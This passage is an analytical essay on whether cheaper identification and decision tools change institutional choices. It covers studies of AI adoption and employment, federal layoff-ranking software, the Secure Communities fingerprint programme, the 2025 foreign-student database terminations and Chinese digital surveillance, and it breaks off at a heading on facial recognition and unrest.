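The subsidy was capped, so it covered the whole contribution only on wages up to about €24,000. Smaller firms tend to pay less, so it was worth proportionally more to them. The 2018 paper assumed that the subsidy affected firms of every size equally, in which case comparing larger with smaller firms would cancel out its effect. *A Tale of Comprehensive Labor Market Reforms* (Boeri and Garibaldi, 2019) dropped that assumption and compared only firms of similar size, those with 9 to 12 employees and those with 16 to 19.

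In their new results, the subsidy accounts for most of the rise in hiring. Permanent hiring was up by almost 30% at the beginning of 2015. In December 2015, the last month of the full subsidy, it reached almost six times its level in earlier Decembers, and in 2016 it fell back to about its pre-reform level. The new contract remained in force throughout 2016, so it cannot explain a rise that disappeared when the subsidy shrank.

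Small firms now appeared to have increased their hiring more than larger ones, the reverse of the 2018 result. When Boeri and Garibaldi controlled for subsidised hires, small firms' increase was slightly smaller than that of larger firms, which would be consistent with cheaper dismissal modestly increasing hiring by larger firms. They cite an earlier study of the Veneto region that attributed about 40% of permanent hires to the subsidy and about 5% to the new contract.

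Boeri and Garibaldi still find that firing rose after March 2015 in the larger firms and did not change detectably in the small ones. The rise continued through 2016 and did not jump in December 2015, so its timing fits the contract rather than the subsidy. But they now describe the effects on firing as "much smaller" than those on hiring, and do not repeat the 50% figure. Both versions support the claim that firms dismiss more people when dismissal gets cheaper, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

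It is harder to tell whether the extra dismissals were harmful, because only about 450 firms had any that were recorded as unjust, too few for a precise estimate. The reform also had benefits. The later paper confirms that firms converted more temporary contracts into permanent ones, a change in the worker's favour. More firms also grew past 15 employees. In an average month before the reform, 8,853 firms had done so within the past year, compared with 11,360 afterwards. However, workers who still had the old protection would lose it by changing employer, and the 2018 paper found that their share of moves between jobs fell by 8%.

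### Do firms that buy AI employ fewer people?

AI changes the second cost, the cost of doing without a worker. Because it became widely available to employers at about the same time, researchers have no equivalent of Italy's 15-employee threshold. Instead, they compare firms that adopted AI to firms that did not, or compare occupations that AI can help with to occupations that it cannot.

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, took the first approach. They combined monthly spending data from Ramp, which processes businesses' card payments and bills, with monthly headcounts from Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online professional profiles. The data covered 21,559 US firms, of which 5,633 had adopted AI, defined as spending at least $100 a month on it for three months in a row. The researchers split adopters into the top third by AI spending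 per employee, which averaged about $34 a month, and the rest, which averaged about $3. They compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later did.

Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heavy AI adopters was 10.2% higher than the comparison predicted, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The lighter adopters showed no detectable change. The growth at the heavy adopters is the opposite of what we would expect if AI let employers do without workers.

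However, growing firms may buy more AI. The 1,664 heavy adopters were small, with an average of 27 employees, and their typical headcount had grown by 8.9% in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Comparing them with later adopters only partly solves this problem. In three of the 11 pre-adoption months the researchers checked, heavy adopters already differed from their comparison group by more than chance would normally produce. The estimated headcount gain is also suspiciously large. By month 18 it was 32%, or about nine extra people at a firm of 27, yet such a firm initially spent only about $900 a month on AI. Heavy spending is probably a sign that a firm expects to expand.

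Two of the three researchers work for Ramp and the third for Revelio Labs, and both companies benefit from attention to their data. The researchers acknowledge the selection problem, but their claim that the results counter predictions of broad job loss goes further than a sample of small, fast-growing and often venture-backed firms can support.

The same paper describes earlier work by Stevens that did find firms replacing workers with AI. After the release of ChatGPT, firms that had spent heavily on freelancers through online marketplaces cut that spending, and spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut. Replacement may appear first among freelancers because a firm can stop using them without severance, notice or a tribunal, so dismissing them costs almost nothing.

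A test on a much larger sample found that AI adoption had no effect on the number of new job advertisements one, three, six and 12 months later. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a Federal Reserve note published in March, used online job advertisements from September 2023 to November 2025. It measured adoption by how many businesses in an industry told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and by whether a firm had asked for AI skills in its earlier advertisements. The second measure covered more than a million firms.

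Adoption was followed by the same number of job advertisements or slightly more. Even if AI had caused the whole increase, it would have raised job postings in 2025 by between 0.04% and 0.13%. Liu and Webber do not think AI caused it, and regard the result as a precise estimate of roughly zero. However, advertisements reflect the wish to hire and do not directly measure dismissals, and a firm that advertised for fewer clerks and more engineers would look unchanged. The data also end in November 2025.

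The total may be small because many jobs involve few tasks that AI is used for. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, compared employment with vacancies in January 2026 and found that both still had limited exposure to AI. Dodini and Smith did find a change in Texas, where two-thirds of surveyed firms used AI by May 2026. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, they analysed millions of advertisements and concluded that generative AI is reshaping the demand for labour.

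### The missing young recruits

The clearest sign of a change is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for other firms. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms, which together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divides them into five groups.

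Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%.

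Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. Separations, which include dismissals and resignations, became less common in every group, and among young workers they fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. One would expect this if AI made it cheaper to do without workers while dismissing them stayed expensive. The people harmed were never hired, so nobody has to tell them about a decision against them and they have nothing to appeal.

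Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and two of their checks give reason for caution. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers accounted for that, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Other findings support an AI effect. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them and absent where they mostly use it for help with the task.

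The ADP and Ramp results can both be right. ADP's sample is weighted towards large employers and leaves out firms that opened after 2021, while Ramp's heavy adopters are mostly small firms. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* that executives expect a similar split, with larger companies expecting AI to reduce their workforces and smaller ones expecting modest gains. Routine clerical jobs were declining and demand for skilled technical staff was rising.

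Duke University conducts this survey of finance chiefs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The main wave ran in November and December 2025 and received 603 responses, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that 44% of the 750 executives in the full survey planned some AI-related job cuts, and that the researchers scaled the planned cuts up to about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 0.4% of American employment. In March the researchers saw little evidence of a near-term fall in total employment, but in the May version Baslandze and colleagues wrote that companies on balance expected a small fall.

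### Do stated reasons match causes?

Employers' own announcements suggest a larger effect. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. In November 2026 employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, 28% of the month's total and the highest monthly figure since May, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the count. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

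Total announced cuts, however, fell 41% from the year before, to 692,510 in the first 11 months of 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of that fall comes from government, which had cut very heavily in 2025, but without government the fall is still nearly a quarter. If AI had led employers to make many layoffs that they would otherwise not have made, the total should have risen unless other causes of layoffs had weakened at the same time. Those causes may have weakened, but the simpler reading is that employers now give AI as the reason for some cuts that they would once have explained differently.

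The timing of the announcements supports the same conclusion. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the year's count of AI cuts as 112,713 by the end of July. Subtracting that and the November figure from the later total leaves about 8,700 for August, September and October together. Software's ability to do people's work did not fall and recover over those months, so such swings reflect when a few large companies publish their plans, some of which are for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of that reduction may come from retirements.

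An employer who cites AI as the reason for layoffs may mean that the software already does the work, that it is expected to do so soon, or that the company is cutting wage costs to pay for AI. The last reason has little to do with what the software can replace. In a study of layoffs and AI investments at US public companies, Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, found that some had begun to dismiss staff before investing in AI, in order to free up capital. Ma also cites an Atlanta Fed study in which about 90% of executives thought that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. The Duke survey found gains on average, and both findings can be true if a minority of firms gained a lot.

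A company might also name AI as the reason for layoffs because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. Ma found that share prices barely moved on average after such announcements, though shares in the payments company Block jumped. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that labour data do not so far show AI replacing workers en masse.

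Announcements can also understate AI's effect on jobs. Companies don't announce decisions to leave vacancies unfilled, and payroll records suggest that most of the adjustment has come that way. The 142,393 announced cuts are a little over a quarter of the 502,000 lost jobs that the finance chiefs' answers implied for 2026. Either the finance chiefs overestimated the losses, or many losses are never announced. The Challenger count is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs AI has replaced, and could be too high or too low.

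### Software that ranks federal staff for dismissal

The US government has a tool that makes dismissals easier to carry out. A federal agency that wants to abolish jobs must follow a procedure called a reduction in force. Under the 2025 rules, it first defined the unit and place it was cutting, and grouped together jobs similar enough for staff to swap. It then ranked the people in each group, with permanent staff who had several years' service first, newer staff next, and those on fixed terms last. Within each class, veterans ranked above non-veterans, and then people ranked by length of service, with good performance ratings counting as extra years. The agency dismissed from the bottom of the list. Someone who lost a post could sometimes take the post of a lower-ranked colleague, so abolishing one job could move several people.

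More than 20 years ago, the Defense Department built a program called AutoRIF to produce these rankings from personnel records. In early 2025, engineers from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, worked on a web version, which the government renamed the Workforce Reshaping Tool. Reuters reported in May 2025 that it was nearly ready for agencies to use. Until then, personnel staff at agencies making cuts had mostly worked out the rankings by hand in spreadsheets.

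By that time about 260,000 people, roughly one in nine federal civilian employees, had left or agreed to leave. The new tool cannot have caused those departures. Most of them came through buyouts, early retirement and the threat of dismissal, none of which requires a ranking. The plan to cut jobs was also older than the tool, since President Trump had ordered agencies in February 2025 to prepare for large-scale reductions in force. This evidence supports prior intent. It also suggests reverse causation, since a government already committed to layoffs paid for better layoff software.

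The release date does not show how often agencies have used the tool since. Challenger's count offers indirect evidence because it includes government employers. Government employers announced 23,794 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 92% fewer than a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld. Cuts did not become more common once agencies had the software. The software may still have had an effect, because many of the people an agency might have dismissed had already gone, and lawsuits held up some planned layoffs.

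The expense of formal layoffs may still have influenced how the government cut its staff. Under the main buyout offer, employees could stop work and draw their pay until the end of September 2025. The government paid for this partly because formal layoffs were slow and open to challenge. In a future round of cuts, an administration with working layoff software would have less reason to pay people to leave.

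## Fingerprint matching and deportation in the United States

Secure Communities, a US programme that began in October 2008, checks the immigration status of everyone whom local police arrest and fingerprint. The government introduced this labour-saving tool county by county and gave local officials no say in when it arrived. That makes it a better test than the federal layoff software, which came too late to show whether an agency with a better tool makes more cuts.

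### From jail interviews to an automatic check

When police book someone into a jail, they send the person's fingerprints to the FBI, which looks for a criminal history and outstanding warrants. Before 2008 this check did not cover immigration status. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had to interview prisoners to find those it could deport, at first in person and later sometimes by phone or video. Fewer than 75 local jurisdictions had agreed to let their own officers do this work. *Policing Immigration* (Cox and Miles, 2013) reports that in early 2009 ICE agents screened all the foreign-born prisoners in only about 14% of local jails and prisons.

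Under Secure Communities, the jail still sends the person's fingerprints to the FBI. The FBI also passes them to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which compares them with its own database of noncitizens it has fingerprinted. If they match, specialists at an ICE centre in Vermont look up the person's immigration status and criminal record. An ICE field office then decides whether to send the jail a detainer, a request to hold the person for up to 48 extra hours so that ICE can collect them.

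A match does not prove that someone is deportable, because the database also holds the prints of lawful immigrants and of some people who have since become citizens. People who crossed the border unseen may have no record. So ICE still pays staff to assess matches, and it also pays for detention and transport.

By the end of May 2011 the government had checked 8.4 million sets of fingerprints and found just over 560,000 matches, or one in 15, according to *Secure Communities*, a summary of ICE data by the National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group. If agents had instead done a 15-minute interview for each of the 8.4 million checks, the work would have taken about 1,000 agents a year.

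The matching also removed an opportunity for local officials to refuse. Interviews by local officers had required the local government's consent, but a county that wants the FBI's criminal check cannot stop the FBI from sharing the prints with DHS. DHS at first signed agreements with state governments. When some states resisted, ICE cancelled the agreements in August 2011 and said it had never needed them. Cox and Miles point out that local police could still resist by changing whom they arrest or release on bail.

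### Which counties came first

ICE could not start the automatic check nationwide at once because it lacked the staff, transport and detention beds, and many jails had no electronic fingerprint scanners. It activated 83 counties in the first year, 569 in the second and 900 in the third, and reached all 3,181 jurisdictions on 22 January 2013, according to ICE's *Secure Communities*. For more than four years, some counties had the check while others did not, so researchers can compare how each group changed.

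A sheriff keen on deportation could not get the tool early, which rules out one form of reverse causation. But ICE chose the order of the rollout and could have started where it expected the most deportations. Cox and Miles tested three explanations for that order using data on crime, population and party politics. ICE said the programme was meant to remove serious criminals, in which case high-crime counties would have come first. If ICE mainly wanted to find many deportable people with little effort, it would have started where many of them lived. If it feared a political backlash, it would have started where the programme was popular.

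Early activation had no meaningful correlation with local crime rates, and there was little sign that local politics mattered. Closeness to the border and a large Hispanic population both strongly predicted early activation. The link with Hispanic population remained when Cox and Miles controlled for the share of noncitizens or foreign-born residents. The order of activation is hard to reconcile with a programme aimed chiefly at crime, though Cox and Miles do not conclude that ICE intentionally singled out Hispanic communities.

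In the first 18 months ICE picked one or two counties at a time, so the early counties differed from the rest, which makes it harder to treat the rollout as an experiment. Later ICE activated whole states together. In the last ten months that Cox and Miles studied, over 90% of new counties joined in batches that covered at least half of a state and completed that state's rollout. These later activations provide a fairer comparison because a county's own circumstances had much less influence on when it joined.

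### The effect on crime

Miles and Cox (2014), in *Does Immigration Enforcement Reduce Crime?*, used the rollout to test the programme's main justification. They compared the change in crime in each county after activation with the change over the same period in counties without the programme. They also used monthly counts of the people ICE detained from each county to estimate how much crime falls as detentions rise. They found no observable effect on the overall crime rate, although the programme had led to a quarter of a million detentions.

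*Estimating the Effects of Immigration Enforcement on Local Policing and Crime* (Treyger, Chalfin and Loeffler, 2014) studied the same rollout and also found no detectable fall in common serious crimes, even in places with relatively many foreign-born residents.

This method could miss an effect if activation in one county changed crime in the next, because the neighbouring county would no longer be a valid comparison. *Did Secure Communities Lead to Safer Communities?* (Kang and Song, 2022) extended the research to such spillovers. Opposing effects could also cancel out. *Does Deporting Immigrants Lower Crime?* (Hines and Peri, 2019) explains that deportation could reduce crime if the people removed are more likely to offend, but could also occupy police who would be more useful elsewhere. The studies therefore show that any net gain in safety was too small to detect, though particular removals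 may still have prevented particular crimes.

### More cases or weaker ones

The table uses official figures to compare the programme's removals with everything else ICE did. The figures come from ICE's *ERO Facts and Statistics* and *Secure Communities* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. Fiscal years end in September.

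| Fiscal year | All ICE removals | Share with no conviction | Removals through Secure Communities | Share with no conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 369,000 | 69% | Not yet running | Not yet running |
| 2009 | 390,000 | 65% | 14,000 | 26% |
| 2010 | 393,000 | 50% | 49,000 | 27% |
| 2011 | 397,000 | 45% | 80,000 | 26% |

Removals through the programme rose more than fivefold in two years, but ICE's total removals rose by less than 2%. Cheaper identification did not greatly increase the total because ICE still had to pay to detain and transport each person. ICE's director said repeatedly that the agency lacked the money to remove everyone who was deportable. ICE resembles the office with a fixed budget in the threshold model, except that only the cost of finding cases fell, while acting on them remained expensive.

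With a longer list and the same capacity, ICE could choose more serious cases, and it seems to have done so. In 2011 it removed about 102,000 more people with convictions than in 2008, and about 75,000 fewer without. ICE gave Secure Communities much of the credit. But about 59,000 of the people removed through the programme in 2011 had convictions, so it can explain at most 58% of the increase in removals of people with convictions, even if ICE would have found none of them otherwise. Other programmes and a change in priorities must account for the rest.

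Within the programme, the number of people removed without a known conviction rose from about 3,700 in 2009 to 20,800 in 2011, while their share of removals stayed at 26%. The increase therefore came from more removals overall, with no sign of a shift towards people without known convictions over those years. The share whose convictions were only for minor offences fell from 40% in 2009 to 26% in early 2012, partly because ICE redefined its categories.

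Even if the shares stayed steady, there could have been a scope effect from the start. Measuring it would require a comparison with the people ICE would have found by interviewing prisoners, and nobody recorded who they would have been. An agent was unlikely to visit a small jail to question one driver, whereas the automatic check covers that driver at no extra cost. GAO found that traffic offences were the most common charge among people removed through the programme, at 37% of cases with a recorded charge. Over half of those offences were drunk driving. ICE had no record of the charge in 56% of cases, so the true proportion could be quite different.

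GAO visited four ICE field offices. At three, officials investigated people with minor records only when nobody with a more serious record was waiting. The fourth had enough staff to investigate everyone. Fingerprint matching sent minor cases to all four offices, and how many each office pursued depended on its spare capacity.

### The case for checking everyone

ICE argues that the programme makes racial profiling less likely because it checks everyone police arrest and fingerprint, so no officer decides whose status to look up. Local police do not enforce immigration law under the programme, and only federal officers decide whether to act on a match. Fingerprints are also harder to fake than a name or an answer in an interview. These are advantages over a system in which an agent chose whom to question.

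Immigrant groups told GAO that the programme shifts officers' discretion to the point of arrest, because an officer who knows that every arrest triggers an immigration check can arrest someone for a trivial offence based on how they look. The groups also feared that witnesses and victims of domestic violence would stop calling the police. The government set up a task force in response to the complaints. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's report, *Task Force on Secure Communities*, lists the questions the task force was assigned, including what to do about people charged with minor traffic offences but not convicted.

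The government is right that the fingerprint check treats everyone alike, but that does not show whether police did so when making arrests. The best evidence would be a record of what police had arrested people for, which ICE did not have in most cases.

### Running 1.3 million students through a crime database

In 2025 the government used name matching on foreign students, most of whom were in the country lawfully. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) records each foreign student's enrolment and immigration status in a database called SEVIS. According to *Student Criminal Alien Initiative*, an account by the American Institute of Physics, DHS began comparing those records in mid-March with the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that includes missing persons and people who were arrested but not convicted.

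Andre Watson, a senior ICE official, described the operation when Judge Ana Reyes questioned him on 29 April, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million names in batches over two to three weeks and got more than 16,000 hits. After checking that the records belonged to the right people, they sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 valid visas. The other students' visas had already expired, but students can lawfully stay in the country after that if they keep studying.

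If the federal employees worked 40 hours a week, they spent between two and seven seconds on each name. If checking a name by hand took five minutes, the same search would have taken more than 50 people a full year.

The decisions that followed were also quick. Watson emailed 735 names to the State Department late in the afternoon of 1 April. The department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day, asking DHS to terminate the SEVIS records of students without a valid visa. Fifteen minutes later, an official in Watson's division gave the instruction to terminate the records of everyone on the list.

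One of them was Akshar Patel, whom police had once cited for reckless driving in a case that was later dismissed. Another was Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate whose shoplifting charge a court had dismissed in 2023. The government's spreadsheet recorded that dismissal in capital letters. Under the regulations, a student loses status over a crime only if convicted of a violent offence punishable by more than a year in prison.

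In 2024 the office that runs SEVIS itself started about six terminations, according to testimony cited in *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. These had historically been emergencies, such as a student with guns threatening a teacher. From January to early May 2025 the office started about 5,500 terminations.

Very little of this came from faulty matching. A government review found 23 cases in which the student and the person in the crime database were different people, about 0.4% of the names sent to the State Department. The mistake was to treat a hit as grounds for termination. Watson testified that his staff had looked at the charge and outcome behind each hit. Checking whether the law allowed termination, at an hour for each of the 6,400 files, would have taken three people about a year, which the government could easily have afforded.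 Judge Reyes also suggested a cheaper and milder option, writing to the universities and asking them to look into the students.

A new political aim, rather than a new tool, prompted the search. DHS launched the initiative to carry out a January 2025 executive order on antisemitism, although the search itself looked for criminal records. Watson said that the batch searches relied on capabilities the agency already had, and that he knew of no other student search on this scale in his four years in the job. Without batch matching, though, the same aim would have required either dozens of extra staff or a much shorter list of students.

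### What the courts undid

Students sued across the country, and judges quickly ordered ICE to restore their records. Patel filed his case on 11 April 2025 and had a restraining order within a week (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Patel v. Lyons*). By 25 April ICE had reactivated the records of three of the six plaintiffs in a New Jersey case, *Doe v. Noem* (2025), and was reportedly writing a policy on terminations. It later restored every record it had terminated under the initiative. Restoring a database entry takes as little work as changing it, so ICE could easily correct the records once a court ordered it to.

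The students bore most of the burden of getting that far. One of Patel's lawyers told the court that he represented about 125 students, none of whom had received any warning. Students who could not afford a lawyer had to rely on others' lawsuits.

The government argued that a terminated record was only a red flag for investigators, that the students had remained lawfully present, and that the cases were moot once it had restored the records. Judges rejected these arguments. New India Abroad's *U.S. court rebukes ICE for unlawful revocation of Indian student's status* reports a ruling on 27 February 2026 that ICE had acted unlawfully towards Patel. In March, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for Bushireddy and barred the government from terminating her record for any reason not found in law. She noted that ICE's new policy still let it terminate records on "evidence" of a violation, with no further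 safeguards on how it judged that evidence. Other students won similar rulings in South Dakota in June, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), and in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in July, in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026).

As of Sooknanan's ruling, the State Department had apparently not restored the visas it had revoked, so a student who left the country would have to apply for a new one to return. A judge in Boston ruled in March 2026 that a higher education group could pursue its challenge to the mass revocations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026).

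### Why deportations fell while the matching continued

Easier identification does not seem to have driven deportations by itself. The Secure Communities check covered the whole country from January 2013, yet ICE deported 45% fewer people with convictions from the interior in 2014 than in 2012, a fall of 69,000, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *ICE Enforcement Collapses Further in 2014*. The centre, which favours lower immigration, attributes the decline to the Obama administration's instructions to use discretion in choosing cases.

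In November 2014 DHS replaced Secure Communities with a programme that focused on people convicted of serious crimes. The FBI kept sending every set of prints to DHS, and ICE says that the matching "remained constant". For this reason, the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, covers both programmes in one data series, as its *About the Data* explains. Deportations that began with a fingerprint match decreased under the new programme.

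Local refusal was part of the reason for the change. ICE said DHS wanted to win back the many state and local governments that were not cooperating. Because the fingerprint search was automated, a county could not prevent a match, but ICE still needed the county's jail to hold the person until ICE arrived, and the jail could refuse.

The Trump administration revived Secure Communities on 25 January 2017, and deportations through it rose to about 6,200 a month, according to TRAC's *Deportations Under ICE's Secure Communities Program*. That was below the roughly 6,700 a month in fiscal 2011, when ICE had activated at most half of the country's counties. The share of counties slightly understates the program's early reach, since ICE had started with places where many immigrants lived, but the comparison shows how much deportations depended on something other than the number of matches.

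The mix of cases also changed with policy. The new administration widened its focus to nearly everyone without legal status, and the title of TRAC's *Traffic Violations Have Highest Growth Rate for Secure Communities Removals* (2018) indicates that traffic violations became the fastest-growing category of removals under the programme. But TRAC's *ICE Deportations During Trump Administration* shows that only 5% of the people removed through the programme had no conviction, compared with 49% of those ICE removed in other ways. Matching fingerprints in jails tends to find people with some criminal record, because it starts with an arrest.

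Fingerprint matching set an upper limit on how many people ICE could identify in jails, and each administration decided how many of them to pursue. The system kept running while ICE pursued fewer people, which made the next change of policy much easier. The first rollout had taken more than four years, but in 2017 the new administration restarted the programme five days after taking office, with every county already connected.

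## Digital surveillance and political repression in China

The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that once digital surveillance helped local governments in China identify likely protesters, they arrested more of them and spent less on keeping everyone else content. If so, surveillance changed the policy itself, which is the strongest form of the claim that making actions easier to carry out changes decisions. In the United States, by contrast, administrations with the same fingerprint system chose very different deportation policies.

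### Paying for services or arresting organisers

In Xu's account, an authoritarian government that fears protest can mainly do one of two things: spend money on welfare and other public services that benefit everyone, or find the few people likely to organise a protest and detain or intimidate them. Xu divides discontented citizens into moderates and radicals. Public services win over moderates fairly cheaply. Radicals cost much more to win over, and protests are more likely to succeed when radicals take part.

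To arrest radicals, a government has to know who they are, but people in a dictatorship hide their opinions because they fear arrest. The government could make mass arrests without knowing who the radicals are, but these damage the economy, provoke a backlash and can split the ruling elite. It could also offer radicals private favours, but either side can break the bargain later. A government that cannot tell radicals from moderates therefore pays for public services. If surveillance makes radicals easy enough to find, arresting them becomes cheaper than providing those services.

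An invented example shows how a county could switch from services to policing. Suppose a county of 500,000 people could keep the peace by spending an extra 50 million yuan a year on services, or 100 yuan per person. Fifty residents would otherwise organise protests, but to be sure of covering them, police would have to watch 5,000 suspects at 20,000 yuan each. That would cost 100 million yuan, so the county pays for services. If a database narrows the list to 500 suspects, watching them costs 10 million yuan, and the county has a reason to spend less on services and more on police, even though its aims haven't changed.

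Xu also describes how digital surveillance makes refusal less of an obstacle. Surveillance in the style of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needs a large bureaucracy of human agents, who may themselves threaten the ruler. Digital surveillance needs fewer agents and is easier to hide. According to Rutgers (2022), Xu's later research found that digital surveillance deters political participation and can expand quickly with little resistance, because people find it unintrusive.

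### The Golden Shield and the county records

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed a national police surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, in 1998. By 2005 some local police had population databases linked across the country, software for monitoring websites, and identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes grievances to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. A later phase, the 3111 Initiative, put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and city districts, in waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

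China has about 3,000 counties and districts, whose governments pay for local policing, welfare and schools from budgets they largely control. Their leaders' careers depend partly on preventing unrest. Xu compared places with and without the system over time, as researchers did with the American fingerprint programme. Xu studied the databases using county budgets from 1994 to 2007, and the cameras using the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China's records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017.

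After 2005, counties with the databases spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison predicted. This increase is not the cost of the Golden Shield itself, which the central government mostly paid for and the county figures exclude. A method that controls for the previous year's spending gives an increase of 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds, which is reasonable if the assumptions behind either method hold.

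Counties with the cameras had about 0.095 more recorded political detentions a year than expected from the comparison. The average for all counties was 0.13, and Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. It amounts to about one extra detention per county every ten years, or roughly 60 a year across all the pilots. Without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, the estimated increase ranges from 0.04 to 0.11. About 82% of the detentions were for political offences such as speech, association and spreading information.

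The added arrests could reflect a scope effect, in which police with more information start to treat milder critics as radicals. Xu doubts this, because most people detained for online activity had used the internet to mobilise others, and the result holds when the internet cases are excluded. By 2017, though, pilot and other counties had similar numbers of detentions. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that citizens had learned to hide. Other counties may also have acquired cameras by then, since the pilots were meant as a demonstration for the rest of the country.

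### Did the money come out of welfare?

The evidence on public services is weaker. Counties with the databases spent about 29 million yuan more a year on security than the comparison predicted, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere.

The same figures could arise if counties that spent more on police simply had less left for everything else. Xu argues that the cuts would then equal the increase in police spending, whereas they were about 60% larger. This argument is not convincing, because the difference is 16 million yuan and the standard errors on the welfare and education estimates are about 12 million yuan each. The cuts also include a 4 million yuan fall in education spending that could easily be due to chance. The reason hardly matters to residents, though, since welfare lost money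 to policing under both explanations.

To study the effects of the cameras, Xu measured services instead of budgets. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than predicted, and produced about 5% less grain and 11% less oil crops. Xu uses crops as a stand-in for county spending on agriculture. Xu found no detectable change in welfare centres, their beds or the number of school pupils. Counties chosen for a city camera scheme may also have been urbanising faster and losing farmland, which would reduce harvests regardless of policing. The data on services exclude city districts, where such a scheme probably mattered most.

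Xu's case for a complete switch from welfare to repression combines results for two different tools in different years. The databases were associated with lower welfare budgets, but Xu's arrest figures start in 2006, after the databases were finished, so they cannot show whether arrests also rose. The cameras were associated with more arrests, but the direct measures of welfare did not change.

### Unrest comes before the purchase

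Governments may also adopt surveillance because they already face trouble. Xu's test of the databases is vulnerable to this kind of reverse causation. Xu counts a county as having the finished system if its prefecture (the tier above counties) was one of about 40 that the ministry honoured in 2006 for excellent work on the project. Police bureaus in those prefectures may have been unusually keen or well funded, and might have raised their spending anyway. The camera test is stronger because the ministry and provincial governments spread the pilots fairly evenly across China's provinces, past political arrests did not predict which counties they chose, and detentions in the last wave of pilots had followed almost the same path as elsewhere before the cameras arrived.

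In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied purchases that local authorities made for themselves. They used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched nearly 3 million government procurement contracts for deals with facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 by police and other public security bodies.

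Unrest in a prefecture led to more purchases in the next quarter. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest, about 18 events, was followed by about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Something else, such as fast growth, might cause both unrest and spending on technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but has no obvious direct effect on police contracts. They predicted local unrest from conditions such as thunder and rain on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, 0.38 standard deviations instead of 0.20. However, the procedure splits the data at random, and the median result over 100 splits was 0.24, so the true effect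 is probably closer to 0.20 than to 0.38.

Reverse causation is therefore a problem for any study of surveillance that local police chose to buy. It does not refute Xu's camera result, because higher authorities chose those pilots. Xu checked whether past arrests predicted the choice, but a county could have had many protests and few recorded arrests, so the check could miss selection based on protests.

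The Party's earlier aims may also explain the repression. The political scientist Minxin Pei told China Books Review (2024) that the Communist Party learned the value of preventive repression from the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and spent the next 30 years improving it. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes tighter control after 2012 as a response to challenges from rights lawyers and nongovernmental organisations. The Party's aim is therefore older than the tools, but that does not show that it could have identified as many people without them.

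### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

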